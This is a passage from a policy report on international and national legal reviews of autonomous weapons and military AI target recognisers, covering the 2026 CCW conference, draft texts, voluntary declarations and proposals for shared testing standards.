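| Guidance on learning | Japan sets seven technical requirements | Its checklist contains no acceptable error rates |
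| Handling of updates | Switzerland reviews changes that alter performance | Japan's checklist leaves out retraining in service |

Some of the stronger rules would require many reviews of software that changes often. As of 2017, Sweden's delegation carried out about two or three reviews a year. If Sweden had to follow the Swiss rule, a single recogniser retrained every month would need 12 reviews a year, at least four times the delegation's whole workload.

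## Could common international rules close the gaps?

Common rules could close some of the gaps, but governments have not agreed to negotiate any. A conference in Geneva that ended on 20 November 2026 asked experts to draft a text on autonomous weapons by 2028 but put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

The conference reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The Convention has separate protocols for different kinds of weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them. Many governments also want a protocol on autonomous weapons.

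### What the conference decided

According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site, the experts must agree by consensus on a text that explains which rules of the law of armed conflict apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. The decision avoids the word "negotiate". In their 2028 report, the experts must also recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether it should become a protocol. The table compares this with two of the proposals governments brought to Geneva.

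| | Kind of text | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision adopted | Undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The headline *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) is fair, but the decision does go a step further than the experts' previous task. They were asked then to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and now they have to write the instrument itself.

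The experts work by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, and on 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The majority could draw up a treaty outside the Convention, but it would not bind those six states unless they joined.

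### What the experts agreed in September

The new text will build on a report about weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. The experts adopted the report on 4 September, and the conference endorsed it. On the last day of the talks, the chair explained that the definition of these weapons depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its intended purpose, according to an unofficial, machine-made transcript from the United Nations. If the example aircraft has an autonomous mode, the definition therefore covers it even if the force bought it for something else.

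The report does not cover attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and time. It therefore does not cover the recogniser on an unarmed drone if an officer picks each target from the recogniser's labels. The American senior review and Japan's guideline have much the same gap.

Under the text being discussed on 4 September, states "must" legally review these weapons. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus on the understanding that each state reviews them only "in accordance with its own obligations". On that reading, the paragraph creates no new duty for states outside the Protocol. Two days earlier, Ukraine had argued that reviews are an emerging international standard whether or not a state has joined the Protocol, since some non-parties have good procedures and some parties have none. That exchange is in the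 United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another unofficial transcript.

The adopted report also covers less law than Article 36. It refers only to the law of armed conflict, while an earlier version referred to all international law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). A reviewer who followed only the report could ignore human rights law, which Article 36 requires its parties to consider where it applies.

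The July draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for targeting functions that were "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described these requirements as essential. By 2 September, the sentence on testing no longer included "realistic" or "variable". A speaker for Utrecht University and an Asia-Pacific law institute warned that the shorter wording would allow tests in a few environments unlike those in which a force uses the weapon.

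The adopted report does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch blames several states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. Some objections were technical. Britain pointed out that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning, and that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output.

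The Utrecht speaker thought that most of the substance would remain elsewhere in the text without the words. The chair's later presentation of the report partly supports this view. He said that its measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But a lawyer who wants the recogniser's error rate for buses in rain would find "reliable" much easier to cite than "understand". The ICRC told the November conference that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was left out of the report.

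The draft of 2 September had a separate provision on weapons modified after fielding. It called for a further review when a change substantially affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Some delegations wanted to delete the provision, saying it repeated the rule on new weapons, while Spain and Ukraine defended it as a safeguard. Britain proposed replacing "substantial" with "material", the usual term among weapons-review lawyers, and extending the provision to changes in a weapon's anticipated effects. The chair's revised draft of 3 September used "material" throughout, according to that day's United Nations transcript. Negotiators kept changing the text until the following night, so these drafts are better evidence of where opinion was heading than of the final wording.

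Britain's formula would require a new review of the retrained recogniser in Section 8, because a rise in false alarms on buses from 1 to 4 per cent changes the expected effects of its use. But the formula does not require anyone to measure the false alarm rate, and without that measurement nobody would know that the change was material.

### Earlier voluntary texts

States have agreed on general statements about reviews before. In 2019 the parties to the Convention endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One repeats Article 36 almost word for word but adds that states act "in accordance with" their existing obligations. That qualification appeared again in September 2026.

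In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper on principles and good practices. It treats legal reviews as good practice, which helps a reviewer persuade a reluctant programme office but gives other states no right to complain if a state fails to carry one out. France proposed that states exchange information about their review procedures. The September draft similarly encouraged voluntary exchanges of practice, in a sentence that the United Kingdom considered the most valuable part of the paragraph on reviews.

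The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader because it applies to military AI in general, including the recogniser on an unarmed drone. States that endorse it should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep their use of AI lawful. They should also test systems throughout their life and, if a system keeps learning or updating, make sure its critical safety features have not degraded. This testing provision is close to the American retesting rule in Section 8 and could miss the same mistakes.

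Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It is only a political commitment, and nobody checks whether the endorsing states keep it.

### Are national reviews enough?

Governments that rely on reviews argue that the law already exists and each state only needs to apply it to each weapon. In a paper for the November conference, the United States said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding text because states could use it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changes. Russia also sees no convincing case for further restrictions and would let each state choose its own forms of human control.

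Reviews have an advantage over a general rule because they deal with a particular weapon in a particular setting. A reviewer with good test results can specify that a recogniser is acceptable on the supply route in Section 5 but not on the motorway, which a treaty could hardly do.

Critics reply that few states have such a reviewer. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reminded the experts in March that parties to Additional Protocol I already have a legal duty to review weapons, and asked for the text's requirements to be made binding. Yet fewer than 20 states were known to conduct reviews in 2019. Governments that have neglected this duty for decades may also neglect a new one, so a protocol that only repeated Article 36 might achieve little.

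A ban would be easier to follow than a duty to review weapons. If a protocol prohibited autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC proposes, a small state could comply without a test range or a statistician, because an official could usually tell from a weapon's specification what it is designed to attack. Checking whether target-recognition software is accurate enough takes far more work.

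Secrecy is harder to defend, because when a state announces that it has reviewed a weapon, outsiders normally cannot see the test results or even learn whether any tests were done. Supporters of reviews answer that states can share their methods without the results, and the Dutch example in Section 9 shows that a government can publish a good deal. But a published method does not prove that anyone followed it. The voluntary exchanges in the September draft would not change this, and a binding protocol would do so only if it gave somebody the power to inspect.

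There is also no common standard. Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision, has long argued that national reviews cannot replace international rules on autonomous weapons. In September, Austria warned the other parties about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Some of this variety is legitimate (see Section 1), but it is much harder to justify one state approving a recogniser after testing it on 60 civilian vehicles while another requires 3,000. A common minimum for testing would remove that difference and leave each state free to apply its own law to the results.

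The ICRC's remaining objection is that a reviewer can apply only existing law. Besides the ban on weapons that target people, the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a bus that soldiers use for a morning, because it may be carrying civilians again by the time the missile arrives. A national reviewer who shares this concern can make this limit a condition of approval, but cannot impose it on other states.

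The proposed restriction would not correct the recogniser's mistakes. If the recogniser classifies a civilian lorry as a military truck, the aircraft attacks it, and the programme office may believe that it has obeyed the rule. Testers would still have to measure the error, and a lawyer would have to decide whether it was acceptable, so states will need reviews under a new protocol as much as they do now. The disagreement is over whether reviewers should have stricter rules to apply, a political question that better review procedures cannot settle.

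### Common technical standards

The European Defence Agency and NATO are working on the engineering side. In 2025 the agency, which maintains the shared airworthiness criteria in Section 2, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence. It gives governments and companies common terms and recommendations, but nobody can certify an aircraft against it. In 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for the responsible use of AI, to help companies and institutions check that their projects comply with international law and NATO's own principles. Like Britain's JSP 936, such a standard can cover recognisers that airworthiness engineers do not assess, but it is unlikely to set an acceptable error rate.

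A proposed NATO standard on certifying airborne systems with learned components would be more specific. NATO has already written a similar standard on the airworthiness of fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft. Each member state decides whether to adopt such standards and can enter reservations, so NATO can reach agreement without waiting for the most reluctant member.

The new standard would be most useful if it covered reinforcement learning and software whose failure could be catastrophic, which the civil draft ED-324 leaves out. It could also set rules for frequent updates and for tests against jamming and decoys. But if its drafters copied the usual development assurance levels unchanged, it would again set no requirements for a target recogniser at level E. They could avoid this by adding a separate part on target recognition that applies whenever people or weapons use the recogniser's labels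 to choose targets.

Even a standard without pass marks would help if it defined how to count errors, because states may count them differently. Suppose testers take ten images of each of 100 civilian lorries, and the recogniser wrongly flags ten of the 1,000 images. One state counts images and reports an error rate of 1 per cent. Another counts a lorry as wrongly flagged if the recogniser gets any of its ten images wrong. If the ten errors fall on ten different lorries, the second state reports 10 per cent. Neither state can make much use of the other's figures until they agree on a definition.

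### What could states share without revealing capabilities?

Turkey also stated for the record in September that nothing in the report requires states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Most armed forces would insist on the same, but they could still share quite a lot else.

| States could share | They could keep secret |
|---|---|
| The questions their lawyers ask and the evidence they require | The answers for a particular weapon |
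| Rules for counting trials and errors | The error rates |
| A list of civilian vehicles, viewing angles and weather conditions to test | Images from their own sensors |
| Kinds of civilian vehicle that recognisers have mistaken for military ones | The aircraft and software version that made the mistake |
| Contract terms on test data and retraining | The supplier's data and prices |

The third row is the most promising. Much of the data a recogniser needs is secret, such as how an enemy's new missile launcher looks in infrared, but buses, ambulances and milk lorries are on public roads everywhere. The legal reviewer cares most about mistakes on these civilian vehicles. States could agree on a list of 20 kinds and require at least 300 different examples of each. Each state would film them with its own sensor and disclose only whether its recogniser passed. If a recogniser raises no false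 alarms on 300 vehicles of one kind, the 3/n rule from Section 3 supports an error rate of at most 1 per cent for that kind under the test conditions.

Filming 6,000 vehicles is expensive for one country. Ten allies that operate the same sensor could film 600 each and pool the images. They could withhold some from the developer so that nobody could train the recogniser to pass the test.

States need to take more care when sharing failures. An enemy who learns that a recogniser misses trucks with insulated exhausts will insulate its trucks, so states should keep such mistakes secret. A warning that recognisers tend to confuse buses with military trucks is less useful to an enemy, but it could still park buses where it wanted an attacker to waste missiles or kill civilians.

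Lawyers can compare their methods without discussing a real weapon. During the September talks, UNIDIR ran four workshops in which delegates worked through fictional operations with autonomous weapons, according to UNODA. States could go further and each review the same fictional aircraft, using the same fictional test results, under their own procedures. If the Netherlands approved it and Germany rejected it, both would learn where their standards differ.

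None of this would show whether a state applies the method honestly to its real weapons. Allies that fly the same aircraft could check at least part of that by rerunning each other's tests on the same software version.
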